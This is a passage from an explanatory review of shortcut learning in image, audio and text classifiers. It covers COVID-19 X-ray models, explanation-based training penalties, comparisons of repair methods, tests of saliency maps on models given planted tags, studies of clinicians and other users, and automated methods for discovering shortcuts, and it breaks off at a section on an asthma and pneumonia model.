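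Editing the images by hand showed how much particular features affected the predictions. The team swapped the markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. The negative image's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The positive image's probability fell only from 99.995% to 98.8%, so other features must also have supported that prediction. In another negative image, the team moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images. This multiplied the odds of COVID-19 by more than 600 but left the probability below 1%. Each of these changes had a much larger effect than nearly all of the 1,000 random patches of the same size tried for comparison.

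These edits are better evidence than the saliency maps because they show the effect of changing the suspected cause. But they cover only a few images, so they don't show how often a marker determined a diagnosis.

### How a shortcut can survive a test at another hospital

The model's AUC of 0.76 at new hospitals might partly reflect genuine signs of disease, but DeGrave and colleagues argue that shortcuts could have contributed to it. If the correlation behind a shortcut also holds in the new hospitals' data, the shortcut raises the external score, and external testing doesn't expose it.

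The team suggests three possible shortcuts: the patient's sex, the patient's position, and the projection (the direction of the X-ray beam). Staff often use a front-to-back beam for patients who are too ill to position themselves for the standard back-to-front view. The team showed that networks could recognise sex and projection in both collections, and that both collections had the same difference in positioning between positive and negative images. They conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19.

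That conclusion is an inference, since DeGrave and colleagues did not measure how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. Projection is also a weak example for these two collections. The team reports that 26% of the GitHub-COVID images and 40% of the American hospital's were front-to-back, compared with 58.1% of the positive Valencia source and 4.7% of the negative one. A detector that relied on projection would have learned opposite rules from the two collections, so it would have been less accurate in the external test. Positioning is a better example because the team found the same difference in both collections and showed that it affected the model's output.

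### An explanation that is partly plausible

Later researchers had better data. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) trained ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray exams from a national British database. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.65 to 0.78 at a Leeds hospital trust that had contributed no training data, while many of the original papers had reported more than 0.90. On images from a Spanish hospital, the models' AUCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.71, but this comparison is less clear because the Spanish dataset defined a positive case much more narrowly.

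The researchers then drew saliency maps for X-rays that the best model had correctly identified as positive. The maps consistently highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. More detailed maps also highlighted heart-monitor wires, breathing tubes, implanted ports and annotations on the film.

If an explanation highlights both the lungs and a breathing tube, a radiologist would accept the first and reject the second. Both parts may be faithful, because a model can add evidence from the lungs to evidence from the tube. The model may therefore be using a shortcut even when the lungs are highlighted, and a highlighted tube doesn't show that it ignored the disease. To find out how much each contributes, someone would have to edit the image, as DeGrave and colleagues did with the markers.

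Even the plausible part of a saliency map is ambiguous, because the map shows which regions influenced the model's output but not which features in those regions did. When Harkness and colleagues removed patients with other kinds of pneumonia from the Leeds test, the best model's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88, so it had apparently been responding partly to signs that COVID-19 shares with other lung diseases. The heart borders are even harder to interpret, because the heart's outline changes with the X-ray projection. In the training data, 83% of positive images were front-to-back, compared with 65% of negative ones, and the model produced more false positives on front-to-back images.

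Unlike publication arrows, breathing tubes are related to the illness, because very ill patients need them. A model that relies on tubes might do well on severe cases but miss early ones, when a diagnosis would be more useful. The best model missed about 94% of the mild Spanish cases and 33% of the severe ones. Reliance on tubes could explain this difference, but mild disease is also harder to see on an X-ray.

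Harkness and colleagues tried to remove shortcuts by retraining the three best designs on X-rays cropped to a box around the lungs. Cropping removed most annotations, but the models did slightly worse on the British data, and only two of the three improved slightly on the Spanish data. The researchers suspect the models did worse because they had lost useful shortcuts. Tubes, wires and bones were still inside the box, and the maps still highlighted some of them.

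### Penalising the wrong reasons

Instead of removing a region, a developer can train the model not to respond to it. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, did this by adding the explanation to the quantity that training minimises, known as the loss. Their explanation is the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each input changed very slightly. An expert supplies a mask A, with a 1 for every input that should not matter in a given example and a 0 elsewhere. The loss is

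L = −Σ y · log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σₖ log ŷₖ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers, where y is the true label and ŷ is the predicted probability. The second term takes the gradient of the log probabilities, summed over the classes k, with respect to each input x. It squares the gradient wherever the mask is 1 and adds up the results over all inputs and examples. The third term discourages large internal weights θ, and the λs set how much the second and third terms count. The gradient penalty applies only to irrelevant inputs because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient for a relevant input should be.

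To test this, they added a small grey square to a corner of each picture in a standard set of handwritten digits. In training, the digit determined the shade of the square, but in the test pictures the shade was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training pictures right and 55% of the test pictures. When training penalized the network for relying on the squares, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the same as the network achieves on digits without squares.

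In another experiment, they added measurements of iris flowers to breast-cancer records so that the flower measurements also predicted the diagnosis. The network's accuracy fell from 92% to 81% when these measurements were missing from the test records. LIME marked only one feature as important, a real breast-cancer measurement, so a doctor would have had no reason to object. The input gradients showed that the network was using the flower measurements. When it was trained with the penalty, the network was about equally accurate with and without them.

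Held-out accuracy is a poor guide to choosing λ₁ because the held-out data may contain the same shortcut. Ross and colleagues suggest raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

They also propose a procedure for cases where no expert can draw the mask: train a model, mask whatever it relied on most, train another, and repeat. This produces a series of models that use different evidence, and an expert can choose among them. One repetition was enough to produce a model that did not rely on the grey squares, but on the newsgroup posts, test accuracy was unstable from one model to the next.

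### Coloured patches beside skin lesions

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, applied a similar penalty to a naturally occurring shortcut. A public collection of skin-lesion photographs contained 19,372 images of harmless lesions and 2,282 of cancer. About half of the images of harmless lesions included a coloured patch, such as a sticking plaster, but none of the images of cancer did. A network trained on these photographs learned to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion was harmless.

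Their method, CDEP, uses a different explanation from Ross's. It splits the network's output into the contribution of a chosen region and everything else, and then penalises the region's contribution. This also covers combinations of pixels, which matter more than single pixels in a photograph. The researchers found the patches with a program that looked for areas unlike typical white skin, so nobody had to mark thousands of images by hand. (That rule would presumably need changing for patients with darker skin.)

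| Training method | AUC, all test photographs | AUC, photographs without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Ordinary training, patch photographs left out | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Ross's gradient penalty | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| CDEP | 0.94 | 0.89 |

CDEP did best, but its advantage was small, and leaving out the patch photographs produced half of that gain on the harder test. The poor result for Ross's penalty may be partly due to the training settings, since memory limits forced the researchers to use small batches and a very low learning rate.

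The fall from 0.93 to 0.87 is not a reliable measure of the shortcut's size, because the network that never saw a patch in training fell by almost as much, from 0.93 to 0.88. The photographs with patches may therefore be easier for other reasons too. The most dangerous case is a cancer with a patch beside it, which the network might classify as harmless. The collection contains no such photograph, so neither test measures this directly.

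### A better explanation without a better model

These methods train a model to produce acceptable explanations, so the explanation may improve while the model still depends on the shortcut. This can happen with a gradient penalty. Suppose a network's score for "harmless" is 0.10 when the patch's colour strength is below 0.4 and 0.90 when it is above 0.6. The training photographs contain either no patch (strength 0) or a full one (strength 1). The score is flat at both points, so the gradient and the penalty are zero and the saliency map is blank over the patch, even though adding a full patch would still raise the score from 0.10 to 0.90.

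The model may also recover the forbidden information from other inputs. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on criminal records to predict who would reoffend. Among people who did not reoffend, one network marked 47% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants as high-risk. Hiding race from the network changed these rates only to 44% and 23%, although its explanations could no longer include race. A network trained to give race more importance had the lowest rates, 39% and 20%. Someone who judged the networks by their explanations alone would probably have rejected that one.

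Testing a model on data where the shortcut no longer predicts the answer shows whether the model still relies on it. Rieger and colleagues trained networks on digits that each had their own colour, then inverted the colours for the test. An ordinary network got 0.2% right, far below the 10% expected from guessing, because it followed the colours almost every time. With Ross's penalty it still got 0.2%. CDEP raised accuracy to 31.0%, but most answers were still wrong.

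The same gradient penalty scored 99.0% in the CDEP researchers' version of the grey-square test. A mask can cover a square in the corner, but it can't cover colour without also covering shape, because both occupy the same pixels. For CDEP, the researchers therefore had to penalise the contribution of single pixels, which have a colour but no shape.

Reversing a shortcut is a stricter test than removing it. A network that relies on patches may still use the lesion to classify a photograph correctly when there is no patch. But when a photograph of a cancer includes a patch, the patch and the lesion point to different diagnoses, so the network's answer shows which has more influence. Both tests cover only the shortcuts that someone has thought of.

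### Five repair methods compared

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways of repairing a trained image classifier when data is scarce. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues.) They used five datasets, each with one known shortcut:

- Squares: synthetic pictures of a small square, where the task is to judge its brightness and the shortcut is the brightness of the background.
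- Smiling: photographs of celebrities, with a watermark whose opacity correlates with smiling.
- Blond: photographs of celebrities, where gender correlates with hair colour.
- Camelyon17: microscope images of possible breast cancer from two hospitals, whose images have different colour tints.
- Follicles: microscope images of ovarian follicles, where size correlates with maturity but is not a valid criterion for it.

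Follicles kept its natural imbalance, but every other dataset had a symmetric version, in which the shortcut gave the right answer for 98% of each class, and an asymmetric version, in which it was uninformative within one class. Each version had 800 training images and 200 validation images. A minority group, meaning the images in a class with the unusual value of the shortcut, had only eight training images and two validation images.

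Before any repair, the network for symmetric Camelyon17 scored 99.0% on the validation images and 55.3% on a balanced test, where the tint was no help. The repair methods were:

| Method | What it does | What it needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| DFR | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers from each group | Group labels for some images, preferably ones not used in training |
| Group DRO | Gives more weight to groups with high error | Group labels for all training and validation images |
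| P-ClArC | Removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal activity | Shortcut labels for a representative sample |
| RR-ClArC | Penalises sensitivity to that direction | Shortcut labels for a representative sample |
| CFKD | Generates counterfactual images and adds those where only the shortcut changed | An image generator and a teacher who can label its images |

RR-ClArC is derived from Ross's penalty. It acts on the network's internal activity instead of the image's pixels, so it can address a tint that covers the whole image. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four groups. Methods that need labels were given the true ones.

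| Dataset | No repair | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
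| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

CFKD did best on six of the nine and RR-ClArC on two. Neither raised the average on asymmetric Camelyon17, where the simplest method, DFR, did best. RR-ClArC raised accuracy for the worst group there from 42.1% to 54.9%, but CFKD lowered it to 36.2%. The researchers inspected CFKD's generated images but could not find out why.

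The comparison favours CFKD in some ways. Its teacher is meant to be a human expert, but in the experiments it was a second network trained on balanced data that a developer with this problem would not have. DFR had to reuse original training images, which the network usually already classified perfectly, so there was little left to correct. Bender also helped to develop CFKD. The results come from one type of network, and every task had two classes and one designated shortcut.

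The other four methods need labels showing which images contain the shortcut. Inspecting individual saliency maps is a poor way to produce these labels, since a map can look sensible simply because that image lacks the shortcut. Delzer and Bender therefore tried SpRAy, which groups similar maps from the whole dataset so that a person can inspect each group. It worked almost perfectly on Squares but gave usable labels for only five of the nine dataset versions. On Blond it tended to group the photographs by background colour instead of gender, and on symmetric Camelyon17 it picked out a few images with a black bar across them. The background colour and black bars may also have been shortcuts, but they weren't the ones the researchers were trying to remove.

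Automatic grouping rarely worked, so the researchers usually drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not already know the shortcut could have drawn them. Poor labels could also do harm. On Follicles, RR-ClArC reached 79.8% with the true labels but 68.8% with SpRAy's labels, which is worse than no repair.

Choosing among repaired models was also unreliable. With two validation images in a minority group, the measured accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On asymmetric Blond, applying P-ClArC at the first layer did best on the validation images, but applying it at the sixth gave the best test result. Checking a repair requires images that break the correlation, and a shortage of such images lets a network learn the shortcut. DeGrave and Janizek told Physics World that this should be fixed during data collection, by having every hospital contribute both positive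 and negative X-rays.

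## Bone-age models with a planted hospital tag

The researchers who found shortcuts in the newsgroup, wolf and X-ray classifiers mostly had some idea of where to look. Ribeiro and colleagues had chosen wolf photos with snow in the background, and DeGrave and colleagues knew that their positive and negative X-rays came from different places. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations also help someone who has no such suspicion. They imagine an engineer who receives a finished network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays. Nobody has told her that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the image, and she has only the explanations to help her discover this before a hospital starts using the network.

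### Planting a signal and checking that the model uses it

Testing this requires models that are known to rely on a shortcut. Adebayo and colleagues started with 12,282 X-rays of children's hands, which a network had to sort into five stages of bone development, from infancy to post-puberty. They pasted an "MGH" tag onto the pre-puberty training images and then trained the network. In other versions, they planted vertical stripes or a blurred background instead. They did the same with knee X-rays and with photographs of ten dog breeds.

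A network may ignore a planted signal, so they measured each model's reliance with what they call the spurious score. They took images without the signal that the model did not assign to the pre-puberty class, added the signal, and counted how many moved into that class:

score = P(f(x with signal) = j, given that f(x) ≠ j)

Here f(x) is the class the model predicts for image x, and j is the class that carried the signal in training. Suppose a model assigns 160 of 200 test images to classes other than pre-puberty, and adding the tag moves 144 of them to pre-puberty. Its score is 144/160 = 0.90. The researchers called a model "spurious" if it scored above 0.85, and "normal" if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three signals. A normal model could still rely on another shortcut already present in the X-rays.

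The score comes from changing the image itself, as DeGrave and colleagues did by hand, but only someone who already knows about the tag can calculate it.

### Comparing the saliency maps

The researchers made saliency maps with four methods. One was the input gradient, which Ross and colleagues used in their penalty. SmoothGrad averages the gradients from 50 noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided Backpropagation works back from the output to the pixels, keeping only positive signals.

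They compared maps using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and below 0.005 for a typical pair of unrelated photographs. By their rule of thumb, 0.2 to 0.4 is weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate, and anything above 0.75 is high. They made four comparisons:

- The known-signal measure (K-SSD) compares the spurious model's map of a tagged image with an ideal map that marks only the tag. A high score is good.
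- The unknown-signal measure (CCM, for "cause for concern") compares the spurious model's map of an untagged image with the normal model's map of the same image. A high score is bad, because the flawed model then looks like a sound one.
- The false-alarm measure (FAM) compares the two models' maps of a tagged image. A high score is bad here too.
- A variant of the false-alarm measure (FAM-GT) compares the normal model's map of a tagged image with the ideal map. A high score means that the normal model wrongly seems to use the tag.

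For the bone-age models and the tag, the averages were:

| Measure | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal (K-SSD) | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal (CCM) | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm (FAM) | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| False alarm against ideal map (FAM-GT) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The maps mark the tag when the model relies on it, with scores of 0.65 to 0.81, but maps of the normal model also score 0.46 to 0.61 against the same ideal. With the input gradient, the scores for the two kinds of model differ by only 0.09. On the dog photographs, the input gradient scored higher for the model that did not rely on the tag (0.76) than for the one that did (0.71).

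Some of this may come from the similarity index. The ideal map is blank except for the tag, so any mostly blank map will resemble it, and Adebayo and colleagues describe their bone-age maps as quite faint. The ideal map is also only correct if the spurious model uses nothing but the tag. If the model uses the bones as well, a faithful map will highlight them and score lower on similarity.

Guided Backpropagation had the best known-signal score but the worst (highest) scores on the other three measures. Adebayo and colleagues cite earlier findings that methods of this type produce much the same map regardless of the values in the network's upper layers. Guided Backpropagation's maps may therefore mark the tag because it is a conspicuous shape, whether or not the model uses it.

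The stripes gave similar results to the tag. With the blurred background, the known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.21, so the maps failed even for someone who knew about the blur. The size of this failure is uncertain because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison.

### What a low unknown-signal score means

Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the unknown-signal measure that the maps do not reveal a shortcut the user doesn't know about. By their own definition, a high score would be the worrying result, and only Guided Backpropagation had one. The other three methods scored 0.35 to 0.39, which counts as weak similarity. The flawed model and the normal model produced visibly different maps on the same untagged X-rays.

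The conclusion still seems right, for a different reason. The engineer has one model. She has no normal model to compare it with, so she never sees the difference that the score measures. If she did see it, the difference would not tell her that a tag was involved, because the images have no tag in them. (LIME had the same difficulty with the husky that a classifier recognised by the absence of snow.)

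She would not know that the difference was a sign of trouble, because training is partly random and two sound models might produce maps that differ just as much. None of the four measures compares one normal model with another, although the researchers trained five models of each kind. Without that baseline, a score of 0.37 could reflect the shortcut or ordinary variation between models.

The measure also assumes that the engineer looks only at untagged images. That would often be untrue, since held-out images usually come from the same source as the training images and would carry the same tag. Ribeiro and colleagues found "Posting" by explaining an ordinary post from the collection. An engineer who looked at enough pre-puberty X-rays would probably see the map highlight the tag, but this could be a false alarm, because the map may highlight the tag for a normal model too. She could check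 whether the model relies on the tag by adding it to other images and looking at the predictions, so in this situation the map is mainly useful for choosing what to test.

### Explanations other than saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a model's prediction is to a concept that the user defines with example images. They tested it with the planted signals and with anatomical concepts that a radiologist had marked, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When they tested for the planted signals, TCAV detected reliance on the tag and the stripes, but not on the blur. It was also less prone to false alarms than the saliency maps. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, they could not distinguish the spurious model's scores from the normal model's, so a user who doesn't think to test for a tag would see nothing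 wrong.

The second kind ranks the training images by their influence on a prediction. If the user asks about a tagged image, more of the top-ranked images are tagged when the model is spurious. Again, the user has to pick a tagged image to see this. One common quality check for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. That share rose for spurious models, which could give false confidence.

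A program, rather than the user, might propose the concepts. The researchers tried ACE, which cuts images into segments and treats groups of similar segments as concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried, and it was ineffective for stripes and blur.

### Two hundred people judge the models

Similarity scores can't show what people would make of the maps, so Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before. The participants looked at dog-breed classifiers and rated how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group explicitly about possible spurious signals and left the other group, the blinded one, uninformed. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, influential training images or, as a control, only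 the model's predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Blinded, normal model | Blinded, spurious model | Informed, normal model | Informed, spurious model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Participants who knew about possible spurious signals gave the spurious model a median rating of 2 when they had TCAV scores, the only median below the midpoint. With SmoothGrad, the median rating from informed participants was still 3.

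Adebayo and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that no method was effective for blinded participants. Blinded participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the spurious model one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions rated the two the same. The explanations apparently made people somewhat warier of the spurious model. But a median rating of 3 means the typical participant neither recommended nor rejected the model, and a team with a deadline might well decide to use it.

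These results are much less encouraging than those of the 27-student husky study, which had no control group. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,150 online participants tried to predict the decisions of classifiers, including one that distinguished wolves from huskies. A control group saw uninformative explanations, in case seeing any explanation made people pay more attention. The control group predicted the decisions less well than people who saw no explanation.

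An explanation can also lead people to support a bad model. *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which explanations contained one of three levels of "trust junk", content that can raise people's trust in a model without showing that the model deserves it. As the title indicates, trust junk led participants to support a highly discriminatory model.

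### Clinicians and a pneumonia model that predicted age

Few of these participants were experts in the task. In a randomised study published in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was to be the cause. According to The Hospitalist, the outcome was the number of correct diagnoses divided by the total number of assessments.

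The clinicians saw two cases without AI, then six with an AI model's predictions, three from a reasonably accurate model and three from a deliberately biased one. Another case came with advice from a hypothetical colleague. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps over the X-rays as explanations. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave patients aged 80 or over a high likelihood of pneumonia. The team had trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector. Its heat maps marked the bones, whose density changes with age, rather than the lungs.

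Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The models changed this as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Veeva's *human algorithm interactions for acute respiratory failure diagnosis* reproduces the trial's registration, which included the prediction that heat maps would partly make up for the harm of a biased model. The estimated benefit was 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A modest benefit is possible, but even 7.2 points would not have made up for the 11.3-point loss.

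This failure differs from the one in the bone-age experiment, where the engineer with untagged X-rays had nothing suspicious to look at. These clinicians knew that pneumonia is in the lungs and saw a heat map over the collarbones and spine, but on average this conflict barely changed their answers. Jabbour told the university that clinicians have to understand what an explanation is communicating. A heat map over a collarbone only marks a place, so a clinician would have to work out that the model was using bone density as a sign of age and conclude that its advice was worthless for this patient. The averages don't show at which of these steps the clinicians stopped.

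Heat maps may add little even when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

A plain warning may do more. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments in which participants classified tissue samples from fictitious patients with help from a biased AI. Telling participants about the risk of error made them less likely to adopt the AI's bias. Adebayo's informed group had a similar but more specific advantage. However, someone has to find the shortcut before anyone can give a specific warning about it.

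### Supplying the missing reference model

Several research groups have since tried to automate that search. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) introduces OSCAR, a method that would give the engineer the comparison she lacked. It uses three models: the one under test, a reference model trained on balanced data, and a model that predicts the suspected shortcut, such as the patient's sex. OSCAR divides every image into regions and ranks them by their importance to each model. It then checks whether the tested model and the shortcut predictor rank regions similarly in ways that the reference model does not explain.

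The researchers trained models to identify hair colour in photographs, fluid around the lungs in X-rays and Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, using data in which sex almost determined the label. The resulting correlations ranged from 0.76 to 0.97. As the researchers made the training data more balanced, the correlations fell to around zero for the X-rays and below zero for the photographs. OSCAR can therefore detect reliance on cues that people can't see, which is useful because radiologists would struggle to point out what reveals a patient's sex in a brain scan.

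The method only works if someone suspects that the model uses sex as a shortcut, has each patient's sex on record and collects enough balanced data to train the reference model. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026) presents a later version that finds groups of images where the shortcut appears in different places, since an average over the whole dataset can hide these differences. It still relies on known attributes, so neither version would find the hospital tag unless someone had already listed which images were tagged.

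### Working back from mistakes

*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) starts from a model's errors instead of a list of suspected spurious cues. The researchers collected questions about real images that a strong vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) got wrong. People and a model together picked out the errors that a spurious cue might explain. The researchers then generated images with and without each cue and tested several models on them.

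Generated images can give clear evidence that a classifier relies on a spurious cue. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024), which introduced BEE, a method for finding spurious concepts in image classifiers, describes generated pictures of a peafowl with a suspected cue for "fire truck" added. The peafowl was realistic and filled much of the picture, and there was no fire truck. Whenever the classifier got one of these pictures wrong, it answered "fire truck". It was right every time when the cue was absent.

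A search that starts from errors can miss a shortcut that has not yet caused any. If every pre-puberty X-ray in a test set carries the tag, the tag helps the model on that set, and examining the errors won't reveal that the model relies on it.

### Describing what the model responds to

Another approach is to have AI models describe the inputs in words and look for words that come up too often. SPELUNKA, from Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, does this for vision-language models that search for images. It captions every image in a collection, extracts the objects and descriptions from the captions, and asks the model under test to rank the images for a query such as "person". For each item e it then calculates

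Δ(e) = share of top-ranked images with e − share of all images with e

One model, AIMv2, favoured smiling people and Asian men and women when the query was "person". Images whose captions mentioned an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among its top results than in the whole collection. On a second collection of faces, 14 of the 15 associations the researchers could compare went in the same direction.

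The model that writes the captions has its own biases. Parent and colleagues prove that these don't reverse the direction of the result, on average, as long as the captioner detects an item better than chance. If it reports the item in a fraction α of the images that contain it and a fraction β of those that don't, the expected difference is (α − β) times the true one. The proof assumes that α and β are the same for the top-ranked images as for the rest. The result could still mislead if the captioner is more likely to detect a smile in the kind of picture that the tested model ranks highly.

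They also say that SPELUNKA recovers the known link between backgrounds and bird types in Waterbirds, a standard test dataset. Their evidence is that words such as "ocean" and "forest" appeared often in the captions, which shows that the captioner mentions backgrounds but not that any model relies on them. The method could find a background blur only if the captions mentioned it. Parent and colleagues add that the method does not judge whether an association is harmful.

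Researchers have applied the same idea to sound. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted a shortcut by adding coughs to recordings of happy speech, which raised a classifier's AUC for "happy" from 0.761 to 0.943. Its explanations mark the moments in one recording that mattered to a prediction. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers by Discovering Recurring Concepts*, turned such explanations into descriptions of a whole class. They took the most important tenth of each recording, had six audio-language models describe it, and used a language model to pick out concepts that recurred across 30 recordings. They kept a concept if at least three of the six models had produced it.

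They tested this on five pairs of sounds that occur together naturally, such as applause and laughter. To find out whether a classifier had learned the shortcut, they tested it on some recordings of the target sound that also contained the second sound and others that did not. In four cases, the classifier did significantly worse without the second sound. The largest drop was for a classifier of liquid sounds trained on recordings with women's speech, whose average recall fell from 0.847 to 0.579.

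| Target sound | Accompanying sound | Shortcut learned? | Concepts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applause | Laughter | Yes | Laughter, applause |
| Car | Male speech | Yes | Male speech, car engine |
| Liquid | Female speech | Yes | Speaking, water splashing |
| Bird | Wind | Yes | Bird chirping, continuous sound |
| Dog | Clock | No | Dog barking, sneezing, grunting, whimpering |

The method clearly named three of the four learned shortcuts. For wind it gave only "continuous sound", which a person could identify by listening to the recordings. It did not mention a clock for the dog classifier, which had not learned that shortcut.

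Bolaños and colleagues therefore report no false alarms, but they were checking for sounds they had chosen in advance. Someone who didn't know which sounds to look for would have more to rule out. For the applause classifier trained without laughter, the concepts were "beep", "applause", "crowd noise" and "explosion", and more of the audio models returned "beep" than "applause". The researchers traced the beeps to music cut off abruptly and the explosion to a misheard burst of clapping. The crowd noise was actually present in 21 of the 30 recordings and might be a shortcut that nobody had planted.

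### Reading the network's own features

In *"World Knowledge" in the Weights*, Chen, Li and Peng (2026) look for shortcuts inside the network. They train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce a vision transformer's computations using features that are mostly inactive for any given image. People can often tell what a feature stands for, such as "wheels", from the images that activate it most. The transcoder's weights measure how strongly one feature feeds into another, independent of any particular image. Some of these links connect features that are rarely active together, so the researchers multiply each weight by how often both features are active. They flag possible shortcuts by comparing the strength of links with these frequencies, which requires no labels.

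To check that the links matter, they took 50 image classes and replaced the ten features most strongly linked to each class with their average values. The accuracy of one network, CLIP, fell from 60% to 22%, whereas it was 66% when they replaced randomly chosen features instead. The accuracy of another network, DINO, fell only from 76% to 62%. This is good evidence that the method finds features the network uses. But some links are legitimate, such as the one between wheels and buses, so a person still has to decide which are shortcuts. The test also does not measure how many shortcuts the method would miss.

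### Testing suspected patterns in text

The most complete attempt so far is for text. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) use a language model to read training examples without their labels and propose surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for any text. They run the code on the training data, keep the patterns that correlate with a particular label, and check them again on a separate part of the data.

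This finds correlations in the data, which a classifier may or may not have learned. For each remaining pattern, they have a language model rewrite some of the texts to remove the pattern but keep the meaning. A second language model checks the meaning, and the code checks that the pattern is gone. If the classifier's probability for the associated label then falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern. In an audit of 100 rewritten texts, 94 kept their correct label.

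They applied this to MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. UNMASK selected ten patterns, including known ones such as negation in the second sentence, which is more common in contradictions. After training on this data, the language model BERT relied on nine of them, and the similar model RoBERTa on six. Neither relied on the pattern of "always" or "every" in the first sentence with "never" or "no" in the second, although it raised the odds of the associated label about tenfold. An analyst with only the data would have strongly suspected that the models relied on this pattern.

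On film reviews and similar texts, the method found strong correlations between particular words and positive or negative labels. As one would hope, the classifier relied on none of the 13 patterns the researchers could test. The rewritten reviews expressed the same opinion in other words, and the classifier gave almost the same answers.

The method also has known limitations. On online comments labeled for toxicity, its patterns covered six of the eight identity groups that human annotators had marked, but missed "male" and "female". When several patterns occur in the same text, it usually removes them together, so the measured effect may exaggerate the importance of each one. It also can't find shortcuts that depend on meaning, topic or style, because a short piece of code can't express them. When Ravuru and Srivastava searched a collection of preferred and rejected chatbot answers, none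 of 95 candidate patterns passed the statistical tests on one of its six parts. Because of this limitation, they could not tell whether that part had no surface patterns or only patterns that their code could not describe.

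## Pneumonia patients with asthma and a true pattern that misleads

The shortcuts in the COVID-19 X-ray classifiers did harm because they failed at new hospitals, but even a pattern that holds at every hospital can be dangerous to act on. In the mid-1990s, an American research project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of its models learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

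### Why the researchers rejected their most accurate model

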